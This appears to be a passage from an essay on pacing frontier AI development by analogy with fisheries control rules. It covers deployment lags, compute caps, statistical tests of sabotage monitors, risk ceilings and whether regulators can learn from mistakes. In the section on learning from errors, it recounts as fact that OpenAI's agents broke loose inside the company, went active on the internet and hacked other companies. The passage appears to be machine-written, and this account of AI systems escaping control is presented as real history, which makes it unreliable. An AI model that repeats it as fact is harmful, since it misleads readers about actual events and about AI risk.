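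A great advantage of this control rule is that anybody can count days. It also partly corrects itself, because the same wait holds back more capability when progress is faster, much as a fixed number of fishing days yields a smaller catch when the stock shrinks. If time horizons double every seven months, a model that has to wait 60 days has a horizon about 1.2 times that of a model trained 60 days earlier. If they doubled every month, the ratio would be about four.

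The wait still requires measurement, because somebody has to decide which models are much more capable. A company could improve its models in many small steps, none of which seemed large enough to trigger a wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, which lets a company use only models of at least a certain age for AI research, from a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed capability. A lag closes the loophole because it depends on a model's age, whereas a freeze requires an estimate of capability, with margins for uncertainty.

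The AI Futures Project has simulated how long such rules would delay automation. If the wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A wait of 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

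These delays are smaller than one might expect. Häggström supposes, for illustration, that dangerous self-improvement is six generations of Claude away, which would mean six 60-day waits, or almost a year in total. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that superintelligence would be delayed by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is a reason to set a longer lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest about nine months.

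Simulation can also identify rules that sound strict but accomplish little. Lifland calculates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The Project roughly estimates that a 15% cap on research compute would delay them by a year. This large difference between policies that a newspaper might describe in the same words is probably the most useful finding from these simulations.

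The exact delays deserve less trust. Nearly all of them come from one group's model, which its builders originally tied to METR's time horizons, a method in which they found "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon would have to be before it could replace a company's programmers, so they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up.

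In *AI Takeoff*, another modeler, ronbodkin (2026), changed one assumption, about how fast AI improves at judging whether an experimental gain has real-world value. This moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. A fisheries scientist would keep both versions and look for a rule that works in both.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) compares rules for dividing a company's compute between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. In both cases, the resulting chance is within one percentage point of that under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The percentages are only as reliable as the model,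 but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on a rule that does well under both assumptions.

### Milestones and risk ceilings

Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would stay in place until developers were better able to understand and monitor their models. This is closer to what a regulator wants than a waiting period, which ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. But somebody would have to measure that ability as well as loss, and the measurement would have its own errors.

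Suppose the milestone is a monitor that catches at least 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage. Evaluators would need to see it catch 59 attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it meets the milestone. A monitor that fell just short would still pass this test about one time in 20. If a company could submit ten such monitors, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%, so the rule would have to limit the number of tries. It is harder to make the test resemble what the next, more capable model would attempt, because evaluators don't have that model yet.

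Lifland and colleagues propose several other rules, including one that closely resembles a fisheries control rule. Companies would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch index, and adjust these minimums. Unlike a single ceiling, this rule would let a regulator who saw models improving too fast raise the minimums after the next measurement.

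In the long run, they would prefer to cap risk itself, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month. A constant risk of 1% a month is more than 11% a year, which would alarm most people. Evaluators also have no good way to tell 1% from 3%. Westover, who belongs to the same group, argues that risk assessments are currently too unprincipled to block dangerous models reliably, and that governments should slow development without waiting for better assessments. As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month lag or tight limits on research compute.

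### Whether AI regulators can learn from their mistakes

Fisheries managers can adjust quotas every year. If a quota was too high, later surveys usually reveal it, and most stocks can recover. Even when the northern cod collapsed, other countries learned to distrust commercial catch rates. But an AI system that permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic, might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

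This is the most serious objection to copying the fisheries approach. Management strategy evaluation partly addresses it, since simulated catastrophes do no harm, and the IWC turned to simulation because it couldn't experiment on whales. But the whaling scientists knew a good deal about how whale populations grow, and they could compare their simulated errors with real surveys. AI regulators don't yet have a long record of how wrong evaluations have been, so they would have to guess how large to make the simulated errors.

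One reply is that AI failures so far have mostly been visible and survivable. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, became active on the internet in June and were hacking other companies by July. They expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so they have no reason to make these events sound harmless. Yet people found out, and OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its rules.

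That is real evidence that AI regulators could learn from errors, but it has two weaknesses. First, by this account, the public heard nothing until the end of July, more than two months after the first break-outs, and learned only in August that things were worse than OpenAI had first implied. Two months is a long delay in the table above. Second, people learn only from the failures they notice. A more capable system might be better at avoiding notice, so a run of visible failures is weak evidence that the next one will be visible too.

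Another reply is that a limit can be tight at first and loosen later. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that if people wanted AI, they would be very unlikely to forget to restart its development. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that progress depends on a wave of investment and that restarting would be hard if a pause ended it. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

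Whaling gives the second view some support. The IWC paused whaling partly because it had no safe way to set quotas. Its scientists later found a method, the US National Marine Fisheries Service published an independent review of it (*Whaling*, 1994), and the IWC adopted the method that year. The pause is still in force more than 30 years later because many member countries had come to oppose commercial whaling under any quota. A limit can outlast the scientific reason for it. But whaling was a small and declining industry by the 1980s. AI companies have enormous revenues and governments want their products, so pressure to lift a limit on AI would be much stronger.

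Competition from rivals is a more immediate problem. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months and warns that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first. The 20-hour rule could cause an unnecessary delay of 16 months. Countries acting together could accept that delay, but a country acting alone might not be able to.

Regulators could reduce this drawback by slowing development gradually, as ICES lowers the fishing rate before a stock reaches B_lim. Leicht (2026) favors an adjustable speed for a similar reason in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, because he thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Slower progress would also let evaluators take more measurements before models reach the limit. If they test every three months, they get about one test per doubling when horizons double every 3.5 months, and nearly five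 when horizons double every 14 months. They would have more chances to find that their tests were wrong while models were still some way from the limit, but only if the law slowed development early enough.
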